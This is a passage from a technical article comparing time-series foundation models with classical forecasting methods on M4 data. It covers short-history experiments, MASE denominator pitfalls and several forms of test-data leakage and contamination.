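| Mean of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 0.868 | 8.16 | 0.929 | 10.58 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 | 8.50 | 0.939 | 11.13 |
| Theta | 0.926 | 8.59 | 1.006 | 13.00 |

Four M4 entries were more accurate than every foundation model. TiRex, the most accurate of the foundation models, is also among the smallest, with 35 million weights compared with TimesFM-3's 330 million. TimesFM-3 scored about the same as the entries that placed fifth to seventh in M4, although its developers report that it ranks first among pre-trained models on three public benchmarks. Its OWA improved slightly, from 0.862 to 0.857, with the developers' own evaluation settings.

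Most of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers compared the average MASE ranks of 22 methods, and two methods' average ranks had to differ by more than 1.04 to count as statistically different. The first ten methods in the table are within 0.92 of each other, so the test found no significant differences among them. FFORMA differs significantly from automatic ARIMA, but the three foundation models do not.

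By rank, the three-method average is also slightly ahead of all three foundation models, although its OWA is worse. All three methods were available in 2018, and anyone can run them without a graphics processor. TimesFM-3's licence, by contrast, allows only non-commercial use of its weights.

A second test on the same series used up to three forecast origins, 12 months apart. TimesFM-3 had an average MASE of 0.914, compared with 0.923 for automatic ARIMA and 0.907 for the three-method average. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the tie with ARIMA is not limited to M4's official test period. TimesFM-3 was clearly better than Theta (0.970) and exponential smoothing (0.951).

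The foundation models did better on prediction intervals. For 80% intervals in the official test period, TiRex had an MSIS of 4.40, Chronos-2 4.47 and TimesFM-3 4.54. The three-method average scored 4.76 and automatic ARIMA 4.91. TimesFM-3's intervals were somewhat too narrow, containing 76% of outcomes, while TiRex's contained 80%. The comparison leaves out the original entrants' intervals, so it does not show whether the foundation models beat Smyl or FFORMA on this measure.

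The sample over-represents long series. It excludes the 15,419 monthly series with fewer than 120 observations, about a third of the total, and its median series length is 281 months, compared with 202 for all of M4's monthly series. The M4 entries' scores on the sample differ from their scores on all monthly series by up to 0.03, which is as large as the gaps between the leading methods, so the order of the top few could easily change with another sample.

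The three foundation models have at least kept pace with networks trained specifically for M4, provided that they had not already learned from the same series, which the researchers could not establish. The best monthly OWA in Ji and colleagues' table is 0.894, for OFA, which also beats every monthly score in Liu and colleagues' paper. OFA is 7% behind Smyl on the full monthly data, while the foundation models are 1% to 2% behind him on the long series. With FFORMA as the reference, OFA is 4% behind and the foundation models are 3% to 4% behind, so most of their apparent advantage over OFA disappears.

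## What M4 shows about forecasting from short histories

Foundation models and an average of three classical methods forecast M4's long monthly series about equally well. When every method is given only two years of data, the best foundation models are more accurate than that average. The organisers excluded monthly series that short from M4, so researchers have had to shorten longer ones to make this comparison.

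### What makes a history short

A history can be short because it has few observations, covers few seasonal cycles, or has few observations for each number a method must estimate. It can be short by one measure but not another, and the last measure depends on the method as well as the data. The naive forecast estimates nothing, so it needs only one observation. A simple seasonal smoothing model for monthly data estimates 14 numbers: two smoothing coefficients, a starting level and 11 seasonal factors, which determine the twelfth. For quarterly data it estimates 6, and without seasonality only 2.

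| History | Observations | Seasonal cycles | Observations per estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest yearly series | 13 | – | 6.5 |
| Shortest quarterly series | 16 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Shortest monthly series | 42 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Shortest weekly series, with a 52-week cycle | 80 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shortest hourly series, with a 24-hour cycle | 700 | 29 | 27 |
| Two years of monthly data, for comparison | 24 | 2 | 1.7 |

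Eighty weeks look like plenty beside 16 quarters, but some weeks of the year appear only once in them.

M4 contains short yearly series but no monthly series with only two years of data, because the organisers required more than three full seasonal cycles. Some commercial series are much shorter. Bojer and Meldgaard excluded a Kaggle contest on inventory demand at the food company Grupo Bimbo from their review because its series had at most seven weekly observations and many had only one.

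### How to test the effect of length

The easiest test compares M4's short series with its long ones, but these differ in more than length. A short monthly series might record sales of a new product, and a long one an official statistic. Comparisons across frequencies have a similar problem. Löning and Király fitted machine-learning methods to one series at a time and found them competitive on the hourly data, where every history has at least 700 observations. These methods may need hundreds of observations to do well, but the strong daily cycle in the hourly series may matter just as much.

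Wang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by simulating 80,000 series and drawing their lengths at random from M4's distributions, so among series of the same frequency, length has no systematic link with the kind of series. For each forecasting method, they modelled the interval error as a sum of separate effects, one for length and others for features such as the strength of the trend. The design's weakness is that the series are artificial.

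Cutting real series is more direct. The series and the outcomes stay the same, and only the information given to the method changes.

Restricting a network's input window is a different test from shortening the history, although the two can look the same. Suppose a network takes 24 months of the hotel's guest numbers as input and forecasts the next 18. The full history of 120 months supplies 79 overlapping training examples, each 42 months long. If the researcher cuts the history itself to 24 months, the hotel supplies none. A network that does well with a short window may therefore have learned a great deal from older data. When Montero-Manso and Hyndman lengthened the memory of their shared models, for example, they changed how much past data the models could use for each forecast, while the training histories stayed long.

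### M4's monthly series cut to two years

*Foundation or Formula?* includes a cutting experiment on its sample of 1,000 monthly series. Each method forecast the official 18-month test period from the last 24, 48 or 96 months of the history, and from all of it. The median full history is 281 months. The table gives the average MASE:

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 | Last 96 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
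| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.050 | 0.972 | 0.952 | 0.922 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 1.158 | 1.023 | 0.965 | 0.971 |
| Mean of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| Theta | 1.150 | 1.011 | 1.003 | 1.006 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.966 |
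| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

With 24 months of history, the foundation model TiRex has an error 6% lower than that of the three-method average, the best classical method, and 13% lower than that of automatic ARIMA. With 48 months, the average is as accurate as the foundation models. With full histories, the errors of the leading methods are within 2% of each other.

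The foundation model Chronos-Bolt did worse than Theta and automatic exponential smoothing when given two years of data, so pre-training alone doesn't guarantee an advantage.

The researchers did not test whether the differences at 24 months could be due to chance, but chance probably does not explain them. In the same study's test with several forecast origins, a 4% gap between TimesFM-3 and automatic exponential smoothing was statistically significant, and most of the gaps between the leading foundation models and the single classical methods at 24 months are larger.

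A bigger limitation is that every series in the sample originally had at least 120 months. The last two years of an established hotel are likely to be steadier than the first two years of a new one, when guest numbers are still climbing. Cutting the input also doesn't remove anything a foundation model may have learned from the same series during training. The experiment covers only monthly data. It also leaves out the 2018 entries, which had at least 42 months of every monthly series to work with, so it cannot show how Smyl's hybrid or FFORMA would have performed with 24.

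### Why two cycles are not enough for a seasonal model

Two years of data contain each calendar month twice. If the hotel had 1,700 guests in one August and 1,900 in the next, a forecaster has to use those two numbers to estimate the usual August peak, the hotel's growth and the random variation around both. With so little data, automatic programs tend to leave seasonality out altogether.

*Foundation or Formula?* shows this with monthly series simulated from a seasonal ARIMA model and a seasonal exponential smoothing model, using 200 series for each model and length. Automatic ARIMA and automatic exponential smoothing programs were both given the 12-month cycle length. With 24 observations, automatic ARIMA never chose a seasonal model, and automatic exponential smoothing chose one for 8.5% of the ARIMA series and none of the smoothing series. With 48 observations, both programs chose seasonal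 models at least 98% of the time.

Part of the reason is the way automatic exponential smoothing chooses between models. It uses a score called AICc, which rewards a close fit and adds a penalty for complexity:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{2kn}{n-k-1}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations and $k$ is the number of parameters, counting the size of the random errors as one. The simplest non-seasonal model has 3 parameters, and the seasonal version has 15. With 24 observations, their penalties are 7.2 and 90.

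To overcome that difference, the seasonal model's average squared error within the history has to be about 31 times smaller. With 48 observations, it has to be only 2.2 times smaller. The factor is 2.7 for M4's shortest monthly series, with 42 observations, and 3.5 for its shortest quarterly series, with 16. M4's entry conditions therefore excluded the monthly series for which this kind of automatic selection fails.

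The caution has a purpose, because a model with 14 numbers to estimate from 24 observations could easily mistake noise for a pattern. On strongly seasonal data, however, ignoring the pattern is worse. The next table gives the average MASE over 12 steps:

| Method | ARIMA series: 24 months | 48 | 200 | Smoothing series: 24 months | 48 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
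| TimesFM-3 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.15 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.28 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 3.60 | 1.72 | 1.09 | 3.03 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Theta | 4.15 | 1.94 | 4.16 | 3.15 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

With two yearly cycles (24 months) of history, automatic exponential smoothing had 2.7 times the error of the seasonal naive forecast, even on data generated by its own family of models. Seasonal naive repeats the value from 12 months earlier, so it requires the cycle length but has no parameters to estimate. A second implementation of the same classical methods, in R, produced the same failures at 24 months, so they were not caused by a fault in one program.

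Knowing the length of the cycle helped a great deal. In another version of the simulation, with varied parameters, the classical methods had to detect seasonality with M4's test, which requires at least three cycles. The 24 observations were too few for the test to run, so the seasonal naive forecast became an ordinary naive one. Its MASE on the seasonal ARIMA series rose from 1.09 to 4.26. TimesFM-3, which never receives the length of the cycle, scored 1.45.

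TimesFM-3 does this even though 24 months of data do not fill one of its 32-observation patches. It has presumably learned from other series that a peak that appears twice, a year apart, is likely to return. The researchers stress that their experiments show what the model does but not why.

The failure is much milder in the real M4 data. With 24 months of history, automatic ARIMA still beat the seasonal naive forecast, with an error of 1.175 against 1.306, whereas on the simulated seasonal ARIMA series its error was more than twice as large. One likely reason is that M4's monthly series have stronger trends than the simulated series as a whole, and the seasonal naive forecast ignores trends. Missing the seasonal pattern also adds less error where that pattern is weak.

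### Other costs of a short history

Non-seasonal models have trouble with short histories too. *Foundation or Formula?* tested automatic ARIMA on three simple non-seasonal processes against a version that was given the correct structure and had to estimate only the coefficients. With 24 observations, automatic ARIMA's error was 9.9% to 13.9% higher. So much of its weakness on short series comes from choosing the wrong model, which explains why averaging several methods can help.

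Across all nine simulated processes, the classical methods' 80% prediction intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes with 24 observations and at least 80% with 96 or more. TimesFM-3's intervals contained 80% to 83% on average at every length, but their coverage for individual combinations of process and length ranged from 58% to 92%.

The problem of too many parameters is easiest to see with a neural network. Castle and colleagues ran Smyl's winning program on 10,000 artificial yearly series with 28 observations each, first on all the series together and then on each series alone:

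| Method | sMAPE | MASE, all six steps | MASE at step 1 | MASE at step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl, all series together | 13.06 | 3.00 | 1.37 | 4.67 |
| Improved Card | 13.92 | 3.24 | 1.41 | 5.18 |
| Naive | 17.79 | 4.46 | 1.63 | 7.51 |
| Smyl, each series alone | 17.80 | 4.29 | 2.25 | 6.75 |

A single series had far too little data to train the network. The single-series version's forecasts were about as accurate overall as repeating the last value, and much worse one year ahead. The artificial series were independent of each other, so the shared version cannot have gained by learning about future events from other series. It must have learned something general about how such series behave. The comparison may slightly disadvantage the single-series version, because Smyl chose the program's settings for large collections.

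### Keeping the MASE denominator fixed

MASE divides forecast errors by the average size of past changes in the series. If a researcher shortens a history and recalculates that average from what is left, the score can change even when the forecast does not.

The naive forecast for a series that grows by 5% a year has a MASE of 2.33 after 41 observations. If the researcher keeps only the last 13, the MASE falls by 42% to 1.35, even though the forecast and its error stay the same. It falls because MASE divides the error by the average past change, and that average no longer includes the small early changes.

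A short history also makes the denominator unreliable, and an unusually small denominator can give an ordinary forecast a very poor score. With 24 months of data, the denominator averages only 12 year-on-year changes. In the simulated seasonal ARIMA series, the denominator's standard deviation was 33% of its mean at 24 observations and 9% at 200.

For the M4 cutting experiment, *Foundation or Formula?* used the full-history denominator at every history length. The last row of the table confirms this. Seasonal naive needs only the last 12 observations, so its forecasts are the same at every length, and its score stays at 1.306. The simulation results use a separate denominator for each length, so they are better suited to comparing methods at the same length than to judging how much a method gains from a longer history.

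MSIS has the same denominator, so its scores for prediction intervals need the same care. Percentage errors such as sMAPE avoid the problem because they don't use the history.

### Does more history always help?

In the M4 experiment, the gains from extra history shrank quickly. Using 48 months of history instead of 24 reduced the three-method average's error by 13%. Adding all the earlier data, typically another 19 years, reduced it by less than 3%. Theta and Chronos-Bolt were slightly more accurate with 96 months than with the full history, though differences this small could be due to chance.

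More data can make forecasts less accurate when a method assumes that patterns stay the same over time. In the simulated ARIMA series, the seasonal pattern changes gradually, but Theta's seasonal adjustment estimates one fixed pattern from the whole history. As a result, Theta's MASE rose from 1.94 with 48 observations to 4.16 with 200. Automatic ARIMA, which lets the pattern change, improved over the same range.

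A sudden shift in level can make the prediction intervals of classical methods too wide. *Foundation or Formula?* simulated series with one large jump about two thirds of the way through the history. The classical methods treated the jump as ordinary variation, and their 80% intervals contained at least 96.6% of the outcomes and were about twice as wide as TimesFM-3's.

Castle and colleagues, who ignored M4 data more than 40 years old, later tested the value of older data on artificial yearly series with 250 observations. They forecast six years ahead from either the whole history or the last 40 years:

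| Method | sMAPE, all 250 years | sMAPE, last 40 | MASE, all 250 years | MASE, last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 28.20 | 17.12 | 25.68 | 23.26 |
| THIMA.log | 24.64 | 14.81 | 18.40 | 18.42 |
| Improved Card | 22.51 | 14.00 | 15.90 | 16.62 |

Discarding 210 years of data reduced sMAPE by almost two fifths, but MASE improved only for Theta and became slightly worse for Card. The high MASE values in both columns suggest that the denominator covered all 250 years each time, so a changing denominator does not explain why the two measures disagree.

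Castle and colleagues say the rare large shocks in these series remove any advantage of the longer history. That seems inconsistent with their own formula, in which each series keeps the same average growth rate throughout, so a longer history should help estimate that rate. Even with the large shocks, the typical error in the estimate is about 0.4 percentage points from 250 years of data and 1.1 from 40.

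A small group of shrinking series is the more likely cause. A series that starts at 100 and falls by 3% a year is down to about 0.05 after 250 years. Card and THIMA.log take logarithms only if every value exceeds 1, and Theta never takes them, so all three would work with this series' original values. Those values fell by an average of 0.4 a year over the whole history, and continuing even half of that trend makes the first forecast negative. The actual value is positive, so the sMAPE is 200%.

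A rough calculation puts about 6% of the artificial series below 1. If their sMAPEs are all close to 200%, they add about 10 points to the average, nearly the whole difference in the table. They hardly affect MASE, because the large early falls inflate its denominator. Without these series, 40 years of data would probably give forecasts about as accurate as 250 years would. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that old data make forecasts worse in M4, where Card always takes logarithms.

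In *Optimal starting point for time series forecasting*, Zhong, Ren and colleagues (2024) tried to choose how much history to keep for each M4 series. They divided every history into five equal parts and tried four starting points in each part. For 70% of the series, they recorded which part gave the most accurate forecasts and trained decision trees to predict that part from features such as trend and curvature. They then applied the trees to the remaining 30%. The last columns for each error measure below show the results of averaging forecasts from four versions of this method, each of which already averages forecasts from four starting points.

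| Method and data | MAPE: full history | Random start | Predicted start | MASE: full history | Random start | Predicted start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, yearly | 18.06 | 17.11 | 16.19 | 3.44 | 3.04 | 2.62 |
| Exponential smoothing, quarterly | 12.20 | 11.98 | 11.67 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Exponential smoothing, monthly | 16.83 | 16.94 | 16.46 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Theta, yearly | 17.06 | 17.07 | 16.82 | 3.40 | 3.01 | 2.51 |
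| Theta, quarterly | 11.82 | 12.01 | 11.79 | 1.22 | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| Theta, monthly | 15.68 | 16.72 | 15.44 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.86 |

The predicted starting points lowered MASE by 11% to 26%, but MAPE by only 0.3% to 10%. Zhong and colleagues point out that they trained the program to minimise MASE. That cannot explain the results for random starting points, which were chosen without any target. For Theta on yearly data, a random starting point lowered MASE by 11% but left MAPE almost unchanged.

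This would happen if the MASE denominator came from the shortened history, but the paper doesn't specify whether it did. The program might then have learned to start a series just before a period of large changes, which would improve the score without improving the forecast. The monthly results fit this explanation less well because random starts raised MASE there. Either noisier denominators or worse forecasts could explain that increase.

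MAPE is more reliable evidence here, and it shows a clear gain only for exponential smoothing on yearly data. Using a random starting point gave about half of that gain. Some of the rest probably comes from averaging up to 16 forecasts, which tends to reduce errors whatever the starting points are.

Starting the history after a detected break did not work much better. Zhong and colleagues used a standard statistical test to find the break and discarded everything before it. For Theta, this lowered the yearly MAPE from 17.06 to 16.90 but raised the quarterly figure from 11.82 to 12.04 and the monthly one from 15.68 to 15.91. Such a test detects a change in the series, but the earlier data may still contain useful information about seasonality or growth.

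Discarding data looked most harmful for a small neural network that Zhong and colleagues fitted to each hourly series separately. Its MAPE was 14.67 with the full history and at least 23.82 with the shortened ones, although shortening slightly lowered its MASE. The test covered only about 124 series, and a few with values near zero could have distorted the MAPE. But hourly histories in M4 last barely a month, so even a modest cut can remove one of the four or five weekly cycles available for training.

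## How information about the test period can leak

A forecasting test measures skill only if the method has no information about the period it must forecast. Leakage occurs when such information reaches the method before scoring. In M4 this can happen because some series reveal other series' test periods, because researchers can look at the published outcomes, or because a foundation model was trained on the series.

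### Series that reveal each other's test periods

M4's histories end on different dates, so one series can contain information about another's test period. Suppose one daily series is the price of an investment fund in euros, and another is the price of the same fund in Danish kroner, a currency that barely moves against the euro. The euro history ends on 31 March, and a forecaster has to predict the first 14 days of April. The kroner history runs until June, so the forecaster can estimate the euro prices from its April values.

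A forecaster can exploit this without knowing what either series measures. The program takes the last 14 euro values, searches all the other histories for a stretch of the same shape, and copies the values that came next after adjusting their scale:

$$\hat y = (x - \bar b)\,\frac{s_a}{s_b} + \bar a.$$

Here $x$ is a value that followed the matching stretch, $\bar b$ and $s_b$ are the mean and standard deviation of that stretch, and $\bar a$ and $s_a$ are those of the last 14 values of the series to be forecast. If the euro prices average 50 with a standard deviation of 2, the kroner prices average about 373 with a standard deviation of 14.9. A kroner price of 388 on 1 April then gives a euro forecast of about 52.

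### How the Tartu team used the overlaps

*Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition* (Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues, 2020) describes a program of this kind, called the correlator, used by a team of 24 students and an instructor at the University of Tartu in Estonia. They used it only if the match had a correlation of at least 0.9999 and the copied values did not vary too much. For the other daily series, they took the median of five ordinary forecasts.

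The correlator accounts for most of their second place on daily data:

| Forecasts | OWA, all daily series |
|---|---|
| Median of five methods, no correlator | 0.995 |
| Comb benchmark | 0.979 |
| Tartu's submission | 0.930 |
| Correlator with programming errors fixed | 0.903 |
| The same, with a correlation threshold of 0.999 | 0.863 |

A programming error kept the correlator from running on the second half of the daily series, so the submission was much less accurate than it could have been. The corrected version found matches for 518 daily series, or 12.3%. Its OWA on the matched series was 0.092, so its errors were less than a tenth of Naive2's. Daily series behave almost like a random walk, and a method that used only a series' own past could hardly forecast them that accurately.

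The organisers published the series' starting dates after the contest, so the team could check where the copied values came from. Only 26% of the matches used data from the future. When the team restricted the correlator to past data, the OWA rose only from 0.903 to 0.917.

Ingel and colleagues suspect that faults in the data explain why one series' past can predict another's future so well. They compared longer stretches and found that 1,004 daily series, almost a quarter of the daily series, closely matched another series or a shifted copy of themselves. D45 and D46 match day by day once they are on the same scale. D103 and D104 officially start on the same date but become nearly identical if one is shifted, so at least one starting date may be wrong. D149 can be cut into three pieces and rearranged into something very close to D148.

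If many of the dates are wrong, the 26% figure is unreliable too, and some of the data treated as past may come from the future. The matches also add to the doubts about M4's daily micro series, whose forecast errors are suspiciously small. The corrected program had an OWA of 0.778 on those series and 0.939 on the finance series, which suggests that many of the micro series are near-copies of others.

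Ingel and colleagues recommend that future contests publish starting dates, so that entrants can avoid using data from the future. M4's organisers had withheld the dates to stop entrants from looking up outcomes, and publishing them would also help anyone who wanted to exploit the leak. Organisers could instead remove near-copies of other series and end all histories on the same date, but then one recession could affect every test period.

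### What cross-learning methods may have gained

The Tartu team looked for overlaps on purpose, but a network that learns from many series could benefit from them unintentionally, because its training examples may include the same movements it later forecasts.

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments on this kind of indirect leakage. In the first, Rodrigo and Ortiz used a model that had seen no metro data to forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro. When its training data for buses, trains and roads stopped before the test period, the average error was 439. When that data continued through the test period, the error was 248, or 43% lower.

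Those series were nearly all closely related, so Meyer and colleagues tried a harder case. They trained a small network on 484 series, seven of which were stock indices from outside the S&P 500, and had it forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. The average error up to 1 May was 190 when the seven indices included the crash of early 2020 and 217 when they ended in December 2019. Less than 1% of the training data was enough to make this difference, which disappeared after 1 May. However, the results of the ten training runs ranged from 37% better with the later data to 5% worse, and the experiment covers only one crash.

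The Tartu team's search gives a rough idea of how much cross-learning methods could have gained in M4:

| Frequency | Series with a match | Share of series | Correlator's OWA on these series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 178 | 0.8% | 0.444 |
| Quarterly | 450 | 1.9% | 0.128 |
| Monthly | 1,357 | 2.8% | 0.580 |
| Weekly | 7 | 1.9% | 0.360 |
| Daily | 518 | 12.3% | 0.092 |
| Hourly | 25 | 6.0% | 0.028 |

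Matches are most common in the daily data, but the winning hybrid and FFORMA both did worse than Naive2 there, so they evidently did not learn to exploit the copies.

About 2% of the yearly, quarterly and monthly series have a match. Forecasting all of these perfectly would reduce a method's average error by about 2%, if they are as hard to forecast as the others. Many of the monthly matches are probably harmless, because two unrelated series with smooth upward trends can have a correlation above 0.9999. The winner's OWA was about 9% lower than Comb's, so near-copies cannot explain most of that advantage. They could matter for smaller gaps, such as the winner's 2% lead over FFORMA, though there is no evidence that they did.

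The search would not have found looser connections, such as a recession shared by thousands of economic series. A network could learn the typical shape of a slump from series that continue past it, then recognise the start of a slump in a series that ends earlier. Nobody seems to have measured this in M4.

N-BEATS is more likely to have benefited from the leak than the 2018 entries. Its largest gains over the winning hybrid were on the weekly, daily and hourly series, 85% of which are daily. A network that had learned the duplicated stretches would show this kind of improvement, although better hourly forecasts may explain part of it. Retraining N-BEATS without the 1,004 matching series would help show whether it benefited.

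### A test set that everyone can see

M4's test data have been public since July 2018, so researchers can try many versions of a method on them and publish the best result. Doing so makes the method look more accurate than it is, even if nobody intends to cheat.

Suppose a researcher tries $k$ settings that are all equally accurate, with a true OWA of $\mu$, and that chance moves each score independently by a typical amount $\sigma$. The best score will then be, on average,

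$$\mu - c_k\,\sigma,$$

where $c_k$ is about 1.5 for 10 settings, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. If $\mu$ is 0.850 and $\sigma$ is 0.005, the best of 20 settings will score about 0.841 and the best of 100 about 0.837. The researcher has improved nothing, and on new data the chosen setting would score 0.850 again.

In practice, the settings' scores tend to rise and fall together because all the settings are evaluated on the same series and test period. Only variation that differs between settings contributes to the inflation, which is therefore usually smaller than in this example.

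Even slightly inflated accuracy can change the ranking of methods that perform similarly. Liang and colleagues list scores for 27 methods on the yearly M4 data. The best four have OWAs of 0.786, 0.787, 0.791 and 0.794, and ten methods lie within 0.015 of each other. Their order could easily depend on how many settings each team tried.

None of the 27 methods beat the score of 0.778 that Smyl's hybrid achieved on the yearly data in 2018, before the outcomes were public. If the developers of these networks tuned them to M4's test set, the tuning did not help much. Reuse of the test set therefore gives more reason to distrust small differences between recent methods than to suspect that the whole field's scores are far too good.

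Researchers can also choose which data sets to report. Meyer and colleagues cite a study by Roque and others in which 46% of the methods could appear best if someone picked the right four test sets. Results from a paper that reports only some of M4's six frequencies should therefore be read with caution.

Test values can also get into the training data by accident. The M4 loader in torch_timeseries, a public code library, joins the training and test files into one data set. This is harmless if the user then withholds the official test period. But a user who splits the joined data at random, or at some other date, may train a network on values it will later forecast.

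### What a validation split can fix

M4 has no official validation set, which is data used to choose settings before the final test. Liu and colleagues hold back the end of each history to choose their settings and use the official test period only for the final evaluation. For the hotel, the validation period would be July 2014 to December 2015. If they tried 100 settings, the best one's validation score would overstate its accuracy, but choosing it this way would not bias its official score.

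Even with the split, researchers' knowledge of past results can leak information about the test period. Someone who designs a network in 2026 has read which designs did well on M4's test data and may start from settings that earlier teams chose by looking at the test scores. They can therefore benefit from years of other people's trial and error without breaking any rule. Petropoulos and Makridakis had complained of the same problem with M3.

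A validation split does not detect overlaps between series. The Tartu team chose their methods by forecasting the last 14 days of the published histories. Their correlator did well in that test because other series also contained information about those 14 days, and this good result encouraged the team to use the leak.

Withholding observations to choose settings also leaves little training data for short series. The shortest yearly history shrinks from 13 observations to 7, and the shortest monthly one from 42 to 24. Researchers can return the withheld observations to the training data after choosing the settings, but the best settings with 24 months of data may not be the best with 42.

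*4Cast Lab* (2026) describes a forecasting app for people who do not program. The app chooses between models within the training period, uses the test set once, compares the result with a naive forecast in a formal test and adjusts for the number of models tried. Without that adjustment, 20 useless models that each have a 5% chance of passing the test would have a 64% chance of producing at least one false success, if their results are independent. In simulations, this protocol removed nearly all false claims of success but also made the test less likely to detect real improvements.

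Leaks are easy to overlook even in a tool built to prevent them. During peer review, the app's developers had to change its manual mode so that filling gaps, limiting outliers and choosing variables no longer used the validation data. The protocol also provides no way to count how many models other people have tried on M4 since 2018.

### M4 in foundation models' training data

A foundation model may have been trained on M4 data before being tested on it. *Foundation or Formula?* examines the documentation of several models. Amazon's developers trained the original Chronos models on M4's monthly series but withheld the last 18 observations of each, the official test period. Chronos therefore learned from the same histories as the 2018 entrants, so its M4 score can be compared with theirs, but it isn't zero-shot. The same may be true of the later Chronos-Bolt.

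Withholding 18 observations from each series does not fully hide the test period, because the training data for other M4 series cover the same months. The 2018 entrants also had the advantage of these data.

GIFT-Eval, a benchmark that includes M4's monthly data, also has a collection of training data built to exclude all of its test sets. Google used this collection for TimesFM-3 and TimesFM-2.5, which makes direct training on M4 less likely but does not rule it out. The collection excludes whole data sets, so an M4 series could still appear in another data set under a different name, and Google has not documented the simulated part of the training data. The study did not check the training data of Chronos-2 or TiRex.

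Meyer and colleagues traced the data used by 22 foundation models and found 401 data sets. Only 6% had never appeared in any of the models' training data. Developers rename, rescale and shorten data sets, which makes overlaps hard to find. For example, one electricity data set is a portion of another, with every value divided by 1,000. Meyer and colleagues would also count training on the same quantity at another frequency as leakage, since monthly and quarterly sales of a product rise and fall together. Some developers treat such series as independent.

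Auer, Parthipan and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting with Covariates via In-Context Learning*, found a similar problem when they compared their model with others, including Moirai and TTM. Moirai's training data overlapped with 55% of the test data, and TTM's with 18%. Auer and colleagues trained their own model on data derived from the Chronos collection, so it may also have learned from M4.

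An experiment in GIFT-Eval suggests how much contamination can change a score. It compared two versions of Moirai, one trained without any of the test data and an older one whose training data had an overlap of only 0.1%. According to Meyer and colleagues, the older version's average percentage error was 8 percentage points lower at short horizons, 15 at medium horizons and 29 at long ones. The clean version's errors averaged about 88%, 74% and 125%, so these are relative reductions of roughly 9%, 20% and 23%. The largest models benefited most, as one would expect if they had memorised the data.

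The overlap may not explain the whole difference between the two versions, because they had different training collections. On one set of taxi data, the contaminated version was worse at medium horizons. The published table also gives the same six pairs of errors for two data sets, probably because of a copying mistake, and the averages count them twice.

The data in the Moirai experiment were mostly traffic measurements taken every few minutes or every hour, so the effect on M4's monthly series could be much smaller. But the best foundation models and the best 2018 entries differ by only a few percent on those series, so a small fraction of the effect found in that experiment would be enough to change their order.

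### Forecasting data newer than the models

The safest way to exclude memorised outcomes is to test a model on data that did not exist when its developers trained it. *Foundation or Formula?* includes such a test on 101 monthly series from FRED-MD, a database of US macroeconomic data. The researchers gave each method the 20 years of data up to December 2024 and had it forecast the 18 months from January 2025 to June 2026, the same number of steps as in M4.

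Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, at 0.540. TiRex and the average of three classical methods both scored 0.556, and TimesFM-3 scored 0.607. The difference between ARIMA and TimesFM-3 was not statistically significant. A few large errors raised TimesFM-3's average, for example where it continued the interest-rate cuts of 2024 too far. The median errors were closer, at 0.411 for ARIMA and 0.426 for TimesFM-3.

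TimesFM-3 had been slightly ahead of ARIMA on the M4 sample. One would expect such a reversal if TimesFM-3 had memorised part of M4, but both gaps are too small to show memorisation, and the different kinds of series in the two collections could also explain the reversal.

The check has other limits. The 101 series describe the same economy over the same 18 months, so they are far from independent. TiRex and Chronos-2 came out during the test period, so their training data might include its first months. When the researchers counted only the months from November 2025, which left just eight months of data, ARIMA still came first with 0.722, and TimesFM-3 had 0.857.

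Even when the outcomes are new, a model may have trained on the earlier part of the same FRED-MD series and learned how they usually behave. The researchers also took all the data from the August 2026 edition of the database. Statistical agencies revise past figures as new ones arrive, so some values for 2024 may already reflect what happened later. This would affect every method, though, and probably not by much.

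### Continuously refreshed benchmarks

Meyer and colleagues argue that benchmark designers should let developers train on any data, but should use test data from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. This prevents memorised outcomes and indirect leakage from related series. Whenever a newer model joins, the designers must start the test period later and run the older models again.

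*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that keeps collecting new data. It draws 17 data sets from public sources such as weather services, river gauges, a bike-sharing scheme and cryptocurrency exchanges. At regular intervals, it gives each model the latest observations and stores the model's forecasts before the outcomes exist. When the new values arrive, it scores the forecasts and updates the ranking. A model receives no score for forecasts from before it joined.

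Wen and colleagues report that the ranking on live data differs from the rankings on fixed benchmarks, and conclude that success on old data may not carry over to practical use. Leakage could be one reason. But the live data are also of a different kind from the older benchmarks, so the change in ranking does not show how much of the older scores is due to leakage.

A live benchmark lacks the common test that makes M4 convenient. Models that join in different months are tested on different periods, and one period may include a storm or a market crash that another does not. A researcher with a new method has to wait for new outcomes, because the old ones are now public and cannot provide a leak-free comparison.

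Waiting for outcomes is practical for hourly data but not for most of M4's series. Seven of the 17 data sets in LiveHouse-TS are hourly, and only one is monthly and one yearly. An 18-month forecast cannot be fully scored for 18 months, and a six-year forecast of yearly data made at the end of 2026 would need outcomes up to 2032.
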